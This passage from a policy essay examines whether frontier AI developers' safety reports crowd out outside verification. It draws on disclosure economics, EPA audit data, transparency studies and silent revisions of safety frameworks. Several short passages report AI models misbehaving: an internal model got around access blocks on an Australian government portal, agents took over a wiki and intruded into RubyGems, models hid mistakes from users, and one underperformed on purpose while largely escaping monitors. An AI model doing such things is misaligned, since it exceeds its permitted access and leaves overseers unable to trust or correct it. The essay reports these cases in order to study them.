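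Whether anyone buys more of it is a further matter. Suppose the first unit of checking costs 1, the second costs 2, and so on. A buyer that keeps going for as long as a unit is worth its cost will buy 4 units with the weaker report and 8 with the better one, and p rises from 0.2 to 0.4. But a buyer that only needs to reach a fixed level, say 24, will go from 6 units to 3. Here is how much checking each buyer wants as the report improves from 4 to 8:

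| How report and check combine | Buyer stops at a fixed level of assurance | Buyer weighs each unit's value against its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, r + v | From 6 to 2 | Stays at 1 |
| Complements, r × v | From 6 to 3 | From 4 to 8 |

If the law or the customer requires only a fixed level of assurance, a better report reduces outside checking, even if reports and checks are complements.

Some existing rules end outside checking once self-reported information is sufficient. For example, the European Commission cannot evaluate a provider's compliance when the provider's own information is enough. A customer who only has to record on a purchasing form whether a model has a system card similarly has little reason to check further. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has more reason to keep checking, as does a researcher who wants to publish a discrepancy.

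Reports and outside checks are more likely to be complements when the report is specific enough to be proved wrong. If OpenAI had stated in Astra's card only that the model was safe in biology, without a virology score, there would have been nothing to compare SecureBio's result with. The tester also needs access to the model and the freedom to publish. Where these are missing, a developer can make its report longer and more persuasive but give testers nothing more to work with, and a reader who counts that report as extra assurance is treating it as a substitute for outside checking. The details about outside testing that California's legislature cut from SB 53 would have made reports easier to check.

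### Disclosure that nobody can verify

Under certain conditions, competition would make all this unnecessary, because safe developers would prove that they were safe and everyone would suspect those that didn't. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out a version of this argument in 1981.

Imagine five developers whose models deserve safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Customers know these five scores but not which developer has which. If nobody discloses, customers assume each developer has the average score, 60, so the developer with 100 gains by proving its score. The remaining four average 50, so the developer with 80 discloses too. The average for the remaining three is 40, which makes disclosure worthwhile for the developer with 60, and then for the one with 40. Only the developer with 20 stays silent, and customers can infer its score. Economists call this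 unraveling.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, summarise the conditions for unraveling: customers can verify quality, and disclosure costs nothing. Even a small disclosure cost matters. If disclosure cost each developer the equivalent of 25 points, the top two would still disclose, but the developer with 60 would gain only 20 points over the average of the silent developers and would stay silent. Unraveling would then stop with three of the five developers silent.

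If customers can't verify the scores, the argument fails. The developer with 20 can also claim 100, so customers learn nothing from any developer's claim. The best developer can no longer distinguish itself, and customers have no reason to be suspicious of one that stays silent. A legal duty to disclose doesn't fix this by itself, because it doesn't ensure that the reported scores are true. Reports are informative here only if outsiders can verify them, so reporting and outside verification are complements. The safest developers also have a commercial reason to want independent testers, provided that customers care about the difference in safety.

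Real markets mostly fall between the two extremes. Erlei and colleagues note that sellers disclose selectively, obscure bad news, or make their products hard to compare. Prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and moved customers towards cleaner kitchens, though a kitchen is much easier to inspect and grade than a frontier model. Public report cards in healthcare also influenced patients' choices, but they gave providers a reason to avoid high-risk patients.

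### An experiment with hidden AI quality

Erlei and colleagues also tested how buyers respond to true but incomplete information about AI systems. They recruited 330 people online and gave each 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Each correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten US cents.

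The experimenters put three, six or nine bad systems in the pool of ten. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy label. The label was truthful but incomplete, because a third of the bad systems had high measured accuracy but poor underlying data that would make them fail in use. Each of these six combinations had 50 participants. Another 30 people, facing nine bad systems out of ten, saw both the accuracy and the quality of the data, so they could identify the good system with certainty.

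| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a system labelled accurate was good | Extra coins per ten decisions from the label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 in 8 | 36 |
| 6 | 2 in 3 | 24 |
| 9 | 1 in 4 | 8, statistically indistinguishable from zero |

Full information was worth 91 extra coins in the pool with nine bad systems. The accuracy label was equally truthful in all three pools, but its value depended on how many bad systems had received it. When most systems were sound, the label nearly made up for a doubling of the bad ones from three to six, but when almost all were bad, most of the systems with a good label were bad too. Incomplete reports from frontier developers may therefore be quite useful if those developers are mostly careful. Otherwise, readers need the missing information, and they can't tell from the reports alone how careful developers are.

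The participants' estimates of how many systems were bad also hardly improved over 30 rounds, even though they found out after every decision whether the answer was right. Customers of frontier models get much poorer feedback about catastrophic risks, so they can't be expected to work out for themselves whose reports to trust.

The experiment provides some evidence against the idea that disclosure makes people complacent. Participants who saw accuracy labels didn't delegate significantly more decisions than those who didn't, but they chose better systems. Even with full information, they delegated only 58 percent of decisions and earned about a fifth less than they could have. But the experiment bears on only part of the crowding-out claim. The sellers were simulated and the labels were always true, so nobody had a chance to lie. Participants also couldn't pay for a check, so the experiment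 doesn't show whether a label would have made them less willing to buy one.

### Inspectors and plants that reported themselves

American environmental regulation provides a more direct test, because inspectors could respond to self-reports by checking less. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched its Audit Policy, which reduces or waives penalties for facilities that find their own violations, disclose them promptly and correct them. Facilities also commit to regular internal audits. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. Between 1997 and 2003, almost 3,500 facilities used it to disclose violations ranging from missing paperwork to missing pollution controls.

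Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, examined what happened at plants covered by the Clean Air Act after they disclosed. Plants that had recently faced more scrutiny were more likely to disclose, so a simple comparison would mislead. Toffel and Short therefore matched each disclosing plant with plants in the same industry that had not disclosed but had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two preceding years. The matched sample had 19,986 plants, of which 688 had disclosed. They then compared how the two groups changed over the following years.

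Inspections of the disclosing plants fell by 17 percent relative to the matched plants, although the EPA had never promised to inspect them less. Its formal position was that self-auditing didn't replace inspections, and some of its staff told the researchers that they regarded a disclosure as a red flag. For AI, this suggests that reliance on self-reports could displace outside checks through many small decisions about where to send inspectors, without any legislator choosing it.

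Accidental and other abnormal releases of toxic chemicals also fell by 20 percent at the disclosing plants, or about 0.35 fewer releases a year from an average of 1.7. The declines in inspections and releases were concentrated in plants with clean recent records, where each fell by 23 percent. Among plants with a recent violation or enforcement action, disclosure led to no statistically detectable change in either. Inspectors seem to have told the two groups apart and reduced inspections mainly at plants that went on to have fewer releases.

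The journal version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), reached the same overall conclusion. Regulators shifted enforcement away from companies that disclosed voluntarily, and those companies improved, so the relief appeared warranted. This result is more favourable than most in the literature. The 2008 version notes that most earlier studies had found little connection between self-regulation and better performance, and that a few had found performance getting worse.

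Less inspection can be sensible when inspectors are scarce. Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, found that plants cut their air emissions by 15 percent on average after an inspection. Suppose a clean plant emits 100 tons and a dirty one 400, and both respond at that rate. Moving an inspection from the clean plant to the dirty one prevents another 45 tons of emissions, while cancelling it without reassigning the inspector loses a 15-ton reduction. The self-report crowds out checking at the clean plant in both cases, but in the first, total verification may not fall.

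An important weakness in the case for trusting self-reports is that part of it rests on other self-reports. The figures on toxic releases come from an inventory that plants fill in themselves, and they were collected while outside scrutiny was falling. If fewer inspections made detection less likely, some plants may have become less careful about reporting releases, which would look the same in the figures as an actual reduction. There is no particular sign that this happened, and internal audits are a plausible way to prevent leaks.

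The conditions that made targeting reasonable at the EPA are mostly absent for frontier AI. Inspectors could use years of records from their own visits to tell good plants from bad, while the American states have no comparable history for AI developers. Disclosure under the Audit Policy was also voluntary and meant admitting a violation, so Toffel and Short could argue that it revealed something about the company. Every large frontier developer has to publish a framework, whether or not the developer is careful, so publication alone reveals very little. Moving inspectors around would also achieve little, because a regulator of frontier developers has only a handful to cover and could probably check them all, whereas the EPA and the states had many thousands of plants.

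## What AI developers' safety reports leave out

A developer can mislead readers without writing anything false, because it decides which tests to run, which results to publish and when, and how much detail to give. Researchers call this selective reporting, an old problem in drug trials, where companies have sometimes withheld unfavourable results.

A developer that never tests for a hazard can truthfully report that its tests found nothing alarming. Suppose it does test for one dangerous capability, five times with different prompts and tools, and the model scores 40, 45, 50, 58 and 66 percent against the developer's threshold of 60. The developer could accurately report the average, 52 percent, but a reader who saw only that figure couldn't tell that the model had ever crossed the threshold. The highest score matters most, because someone who wanted to misuse the model would use whatever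 method produced it.

If the developer also published the number of attempts and the methods, readers could at least ask about the best result. A developer that publishes the 66 percent figure three months after release has reported everything, but people have been using the model in the meantime. The developer could also revise its safety framework and raise the threshold to 70 percent.

Developers can leave information out for good reasons. A card with every result would be unreadable, and some details would help people who want to cause harm. But readers can't easily distinguish sensible editing from concealment.

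### Which subjects developers cover

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published with new models with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A source got 0 for a subject it didn't cover, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little on the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly.

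Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The developers' average seems to include some of their later publications, because the reports released with the models average only about 0.56.

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers collected their sources. They searched for outside papers by subject and kept only peer-reviewed ones, so a paper on bias entered the sample because it was about bias. The third-party average of 2.64 would be very unlikely if each paper had also received zeros for the subjects it ignored, as developers' reports did. The comparison is good evidence that outsiders give much more detail on the subjects they choose to study, but weaker evidence that they cover all seven subjects better.

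The scores also measure detail and not soundness. A badly designed bias test with a full description could get a 3.

The trend in developers' reports avoids the sampling problem, since it compares like with like. Weighting the study's quarterly averages by the number of models gives these yearly figures:

| Year of release | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | All seven subjects |
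|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies, so the fall in the average wasn't due only to less careful companies starting to release models. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent one. Google's and Anthropic's reports followed a similar pattern. The decline wasn't steady. The overall average hit a low of 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 and recovered to 0.66 in the third, although only 11 models came out in that quarter.

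The researchers also interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another said environmental impact goes unreported because "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything." An interviewee said companies were playing down bias because of the political climate. Ten interviews are too few to establish how common these motives are. But developers used to report environmental impact in some detail, so inability probably doesn't explain why they now report less. Some other gaps do seem to exist because the subjects are hard to evaluate, and several interviewees complained that most of these subjects lack good tests.

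Outsiders can't fill some of the gaps in developers' reports. Anyone with access to a released model can test it for bias, but only the developer knows what data it used, how much electricity the training took and what it paid its content moderators. Only about 8 percent of developers' reports covered data and moderation labour, and third parties published almost nothing on the subject.

Reuel and colleagues left out joint safety tests by groups such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, because those tests concern dangers such as biological weapons. The study therefore doesn't show how outside tests of dangerous capabilities compare with developers' own.

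### How much detail they give

Vendors don't always give the details that a standard form asks for. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public-sector organisations, has vendors fill in an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets and drew on interviews with 19 vendors and public officials. Vendors explained the purpose of their products well, but 22 of the 39 FactSheets gave little or no relevant information about training data. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". The form also asks for current performance levels, but 21 FactSheets reported no results, and 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy without giving a number.

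The interviews help explain this. The coalition publishes many of the FactSheets in a searchable registry, and vendors saw the form partly as an advertisement. When asked about performance, one vendor wrote that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent. A buyer would want to know that, but it doesn't show how often the reports are wrong. The coalition mainly checks whether a FactSheet is complete, so vague answers get through. These vendors are mostly small companies with products far less dangerous than a frontier model, and the FactSheet is voluntary. But the state laws on frontier models have a similar design. They also list the subjects a developer must cover and let the developer decide what to say about them.

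Developers who release models for anyone to download show a similar pattern. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, and about three-quarters of the cards mentioned safety. Often the card only warned that the model might produce harmful content, without describing how the developer had tested it or what had made it fail. Within this group, downloads were almost unrelated to how much developers wrote about such matters.

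*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which tracks larger companies, gave 13 developers an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The fall probably exaggerates the change in transparency, because the new edition added indicators and scored some companies for the first time (Exame, *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, 2026). Some of the decline was real, however. Stanford University (2025) reports that Meta published no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, and that Google released its model card for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers asked questions. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored considerably better, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Business customers may demand more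 information than people who download free models, which would fit the idea that developers disclose more when readers press them.

In the position paper *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that, for dangerous capabilities, the most consequential claims are often the hardest to reproduce. Developers that report a score on a public benchmark often let others see the questions, but those that report "no uplift above threshold" for biological weapons almost never publish the test protocol or the reason for the threshold. The ranking of claims is the researchers' judgement, and GPT-6 Astra's card fits this pattern only partly, because OpenAI published its thresholds and some reasons for them.

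Vishwarupe and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, published their own evaluations. But Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk assessment, and outsiders could not repeat the tests behind its safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues regard this as the most cooperative kind of disclosure currently available.

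Astra's virology scores show that a small detail about scoring can change how readers interpret a result. A reader who didn't know that OpenAI had counted refusals as correct answers might have blamed the gap between OpenAI's and SecureBio's scores on chance or a mistake by one of them. But Astra and Mythos Preview are only two models, both from developers that give outsiders access. Comparing many system cards with outside tests of the same capabilities, including cards from less cooperative developers, would give much better evidence of how much developers skew their results.

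### When they tell anyone

On June 18, 2026, an internal OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines got around repeated blocks on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. It reached non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the agency on September 10, through a public mailbox that staff checked once a day.

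OpenAI itself didn't know for about eight of those twelve weeks, but it chose to wait for the remaining four or so. It explained that it had wanted to finish investigating before it told the authorities, according to Diário de Notícias' *OpenAI admite falha após IA aceder a plataformas do Governo australiano*. Services Australia needed to know early so that it could secure the portal and run its own investigation. A company has some reason to confirm the facts before it alarms a government, but Services Australia couldn't weigh that reason against its own need because it didn't know about the incident. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

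On September 16, six days after the email, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of its models misbehaving. The Medicare breach wasn't among them. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, any employee can flag an incident, and the company's investigators then decide whether it warrants disclosure. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little more investigation within twelve, but it set no fixed timetable for complex cases, which include incidents that affect someone outside the company. OpenAI therefore gives itself the most time on the cases that outsiders most urgently need to hear about, though it intends to publish an initial notice of them as soon as possible.

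OpenAI also decides what counts as an incident. In early September, Reuters reported that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that OpenAI officials had known and chosen not to disclose it. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports the company's response that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties had made them public. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late.

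Even a timely report leaves out how often such cases occur. OpenAI cautioned that its six reports describe individual cases and are not evidence of frequency. The warning is fair, but readers still can't tell whether those six are most of the cases or a tiny fraction.

Legal deadlines would only partly fix reporting delays. In the Medicare case, a deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident could have shortened the four weeks after discovery but not the eight before it. California's 15-day rule, if it had applied at all, would have sent the report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the Australian government. In November that government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

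### How strong the incentive to mislead is

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have "only weak incentives to mislead" about the models they use for their own research and engineering, which outsiders see least. SB 53 requires developers to publish how they assess and reduce the risks of internal use, so if a claim later turns out to be false or incomplete, regulators and others can confront the developer with what it wrote.

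Developers do publish unflattering material that a company concerned only with looking good would have left out. OpenAI's six reports described models that hid mistakes from users, and the company conceded in its Astra card that its monitors mostly missed a model that was underperforming on purpose.

But the record deters a developer only if someone is likely to find out what it hid. In the earlier example, reporting a hazard cost $20 million, being caught hiding it cost $100 million, and the chance of being caught without outside testers was 10 percent. A written record makes it harder to plead ignorance, but even if that raises the loss to $150 million, hiding the hazard costs $15 million on average, which is still less than reporting it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check, and they want stronger external oversight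 for that reason.

Their argument also works better for false statements than for omissions. A developer that writes "we found no sign of X" when it did find one has created evidence against itself. If it never ran the test, or ran it and described the result in one vague sentence, little in the record can later be proved wrong. Most of the omissions in Reuel and colleagues' sample are of this kind, as are the empty answers on the FactSheets. Charnock and colleagues, citing METR, also mention that pressure to publish could discourage developers from looking too closely at their own practices. A disclosure duty could therefore make reports more truthful while leading developers to investigate less.

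### Crowding out or filling gaps

Reuel and colleagues found that sensitive content got the most consistent attention from both developers and third parties, while data and moderation labour got very little from either. If developers' reports displaced outside work, outsiders should be least active on the subjects that developers cover best. The pattern at these extremes is nearly the reverse, which looks more like reports and outside checks being complements. For labour, this is because outsiders have nothing to work with until developers disclose something. For sensitive content, a simpler explanation is that it is easier to measure than most of the other subjects, which would attract both groups even if neither took any notice of the other.

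Outsiders seem to be filling gaps in developers' reporting on bias and unequal performance, though they don't choose those gaps very systematically. They mostly test well-known American and Chinese models, so an obscure model with a poor report may get no outside attention.

The dates also limit what this evidence can show about regulation. Reuel and colleagues finished collecting sources in October 2025, before SB 53 took effect and when the EU code was a few months old. Most of the decline in reporting therefore happened before regulators formally relied on these reports. The recovery in the third quarter of 2025 coincided with the arrival of the EU code, and Exame notes that companies that signed the code tend to score slightly higher on the transparency index. But one quarter with 11 models is very weak evidence, and more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

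The FactSheets come closer to a case of official reliance. Agencies that couldn't judge a vendor's answers often relied on outside certifications of its security and general management, which don't cover matters such as bias. An agency might treat a complete FactSheet as a reason not to investigate further, but Kuehnert and colleagues had no comparison group of agencies that bought AI without one. There may also have been little checking to displace, since earlier research they cite, based on records requests to 42 American agencies, found that governments consistently lacked basic information about the AI systems they used. Some officials asked questions when answers were vague, and most of the vendors said they would welcome more rigorous evaluation, partly to distinguish themselves from competitors.

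Outside scrutiny sometimes leads developers to disclose more in their own reports. In 2024, Stanford CRFM, which produces the transparency index, had developers submit reports instead of searching for the information itself. The average score rose by 21 points, and each developer disclosed new information on about 17 indicators (Stanford CRFM, 2024). OpenAI promised criteria for reporting lesser incidents after Reuters exposed the German wiki. But this kind of pressure depends on developers' cooperation or on luck. For the 2025 index, only seven of the 13 companies submitted reports, and the researchers had to prepare the other six, including Anthropic's and xAI's (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

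How far outsiders can fill these gaps depends on their access. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), drawing on Stanford's AI Index, reports that developers mostly release models through interfaces that limit what users can do with them, and that they rarely share training code. Outsiders can still study bias with that level of access, but they can't test an unreleased model unless the developer lets them. Charnock and colleagues describe one such case, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess their internal models. In the Medicare case, Services Australia was the only outsider that could have noticed the breach, and it apparently learned of it from OpenAI's email.

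## How compliance can become a matter of paperwork

A developer that gives a vague answer in its report usually breaks no rule, because the law lets it choose the wording. The developer also writes its own promises about future conduct. Under SB 53, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a fine, and only the Attorney General can sue, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. The state therefore judges the developer against a standard that the developer wrote and can later rewrite. A company worried about penalties can improve its practices or lower its promises, and lowering the promises is usually cheaper.

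Suppose a developer's framework states that outside experts will test each model before release. The developer releases four models in a year, and outside experts test all four. It then changes the framework to state that outside experts may test a model where appropriate. The next year it releases four more models, and outside experts test one. The developer complied fully in both years, and a compliance auditor would give it the same clean report for each, but in the second year it released three models without outside testing. It could have skipped the one remaining test and still complied, since the developer decides when a test is appropriate.

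Suppose a competitor keeps the stricter sentence, but outsiders test only three of its four models one year. The competitor has broken the law, even though it got three times as much outside testing as the first developer did that year.

Schwab argues in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks a Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that New York's law rewards frameworks that minimise the risk of a non-compliance finding instead of the risk of catastrophe. The European code is less vulnerable to this problem because a signatory that weakened the wording of its own framework would still have to meet the code's requirement for outside tests, subject to the exemptions.

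Compliance theater is activity that satisfies a rule on paper without changing the developer's safety decisions. Weak wording makes this easier but doesn't show that it is happening, because a developer that says only that it "may" test its models could still test every one.

### Why organisations display rules they don't follow

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. When a structure conflicts with the work, an organisation can keep it officially but not follow it in practice, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They also expected such organisations to avoid inspection, since an inspector might notice this. If that applies to AI developers, a company with an impressive framework that it doesn't follow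 has an extra reason to keep outside testers away.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the spread of auditing, especially in Britain, Michael Power argued that auditors often checked an organisation's internal controls and not the work those controls were supposed to govern. Such audits can become a ritual that reassures people but gives them little information, and organisations learn to build systems that are easy to audit. The Illinois audit, which covers compliance and internal controls, could develop the same problems, in which case more outside checking would add little verification.

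Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but left unclear what compliance required. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, and judges gradually came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment, so employers had partly decided what the law meant. This fits frontier AI fairly well, except that the developers' practice became law through legislation rather than court rulings. Developers were already publishing safety frameworks when legislators required them to.

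### What the frameworks promise

Real frameworks use wording close to the "where appropriate" in the invented example. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that most developers used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major actions such as pausing development, and often left it unclear who had the final decision. Several also measured their risk relative to competitors, which would let the whole industry's standards fall together.

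Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A developer that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The gap between the best practice and the median was widest for governance, where the best practice scored 75 percent and the median was 20 percent. Governance means who makes decisions and who checks them, so a developer could close much of that gap without new science.

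Seven of the twelve developers scored zero for internal audit, in which a company's own staff check whether it follows its procedures. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. An outside auditor with limited time would have to do more from scratch at a company without internal audit, although internal audit isn't itself independent verification.

The scores rate documents rather than conduct, so a careful company with a short framework would score badly. Three of the researchers had also co-written the risk management proposal they used as the benchmark, and a different benchmark could give quite different scores. Their conclusion that frameworks are more useful for a company's own improvement than for outside accountability depends less on the exact scores. If a company promises only to "consider" pausing, an outsider can hardly show that it broke the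 promise.

### How the promises change

Stelling and colleagues mostly scored each framework at a single point in time, while *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions. Zhu collected 43 versions of frameworks from twelve developers, along with nine related documents and each developer's accounts of its revisions. Seven of the developers had published more than one labelled version. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions, counting as a commitment any statement that the developer does, will or may do something.

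A change was material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, strength, consequences, who was responsible, or what the developer would disclose. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's changelog or announcement would learn of each change. A change was announced if the account made clear what had changed and in which direction. It was partly announced if the account named only the general subject, and silent if the account didn't mention it even in that way. The silent revision rate has two versions:

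strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Eight revisions came with an account that Zhu could score this way. Developers announced 140 of the 392 material changes in those revisions, partly announced 134 and did not mention 118. The share of changes that went unannounced was therefore 64 percent if partly announced changes are included (the strict rate) and 30 percent if they are not (the lenient rate).

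| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
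| Microsoft, first to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

The other four revisions, all xAI's, are not in the rates because they came with no account of the changes. Counting their 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71 percent. But Zhu also left out five Anthropic revisions for which the company had published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Anthropic didn't publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision.

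Across all twelve revisions, 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Zhu counted a change that strengthened a commitment in some ways and weakened it in others as a weakening; without those changes the figure is 70 percent. Neither figure includes the 173 commitments that developers added. If these count as changes too, the share falls to just under half, so the 75 percent figure on its own makes the trend look worse than it was.

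Weakenings were also harder to notice. Under the strict standard, 70 percent of them were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the figures were nearly the same, at 33 and 30 percent. Developers mentioned the affected subject about as often in both cases, but they were less likely to make clear that a promise had become weaker than that one had become stronger. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one danger threshold partly by AI progress at about twice the 2020–2024 rate. It dropped the number and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

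Zhu considers two explanations for gaps in changelogs. The first, from Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster, is that specialisation stops anyone in an organisation from seeing everything that has changed. That would leave gaps but wouldn't make them favour the company. The second explanation, decoupling, would make them favour the company, because a company that wants to look responsible has more reason to describe what it added. Zhu doesn't infer intent, since the people who write changelogs may just be more enthusiastic about the new parts.

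A system built on Anthropic's Claude classified all 710 commitments, including Anthropic's own. Zhu then reviewed 244 individually, spot-checked 45 of the rest and later re-examined 249 that repeat runs had classified differently. No other person coded any of them independently, and Zhu had also written the coding rules. On a sample of 50, two other Claude models' classifications closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material and on their direction, but much less on whether the developer had announced them. The lenient rate is especially sensitive to such judgements. It fell from 53 to 30 percent after the re-examination, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. The finding that most changes to existing promises weakened them is therefore better supported than the finding about unannounced changes.

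Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but this hasn't obviously made the changes easier to see. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three scored revisions before that date and 67 percent for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show an effect in either direction. A developer can explain why it revised a framework without listing what it revised, so Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every change.

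In one small case, a legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary commitment. Microsoft had committed to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months. In 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, which is also the European code's minimum for reassessing a framework. Microsoft's changelog described the change as aligning with "regulatory obligations". The crowding-out claim predicts this pattern, although the change reduced Microsoft's own review rather than outside testing.

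Only 20 of the material changes concerned third parties. OpenAI, for example, had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to deepen the testing of its models. The next version, from 2025, kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned the change. This is almost the same as the change from "will" to "may" in the invented example.

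### Separate documents for the law

A developer can also leave its ambitious framework alone and give the state a different one. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls the compliance document significantly thinner, because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. If Gallagher is right, Anthropic's detailed promises are voluntary, and an auditor who checked the vague ones that are legally binding would probably find that the company had complied. Gallagher was writing for The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and has accused several of them of breaking their promises. Zhu adds that Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions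 of the compliance document, so readers can't check its changelog against them.

OpenAI did the same in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's legal duties, while the older Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" and includes practices that go beyond the law.

Developers have an innocent reason to put their ambitious promises in a voluntary document. If every published promise could lead to a fine, a cautious lawyer would cut the ambitious ones. A voluntary document keeps them public, but the state can't easily enforce them.

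The legal document isn't always the weaker one. OpenAI's legal document assigns each model a risk tier for loss of human control, a danger that its Preparedness Framework doesn't assess. Regulation therefore seems to have led OpenAI to make an extra promise, which soon became the subject of an allegation.

### Alleged breaches

In February 2026, The Midas Project made its first allegation under SB 53, about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that this was the first model OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research, and The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

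OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and internal expert judgement that this model couldn't, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it in the model's accompanying report, and run the tests that determined whether the safeguards applied under that interpretation. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

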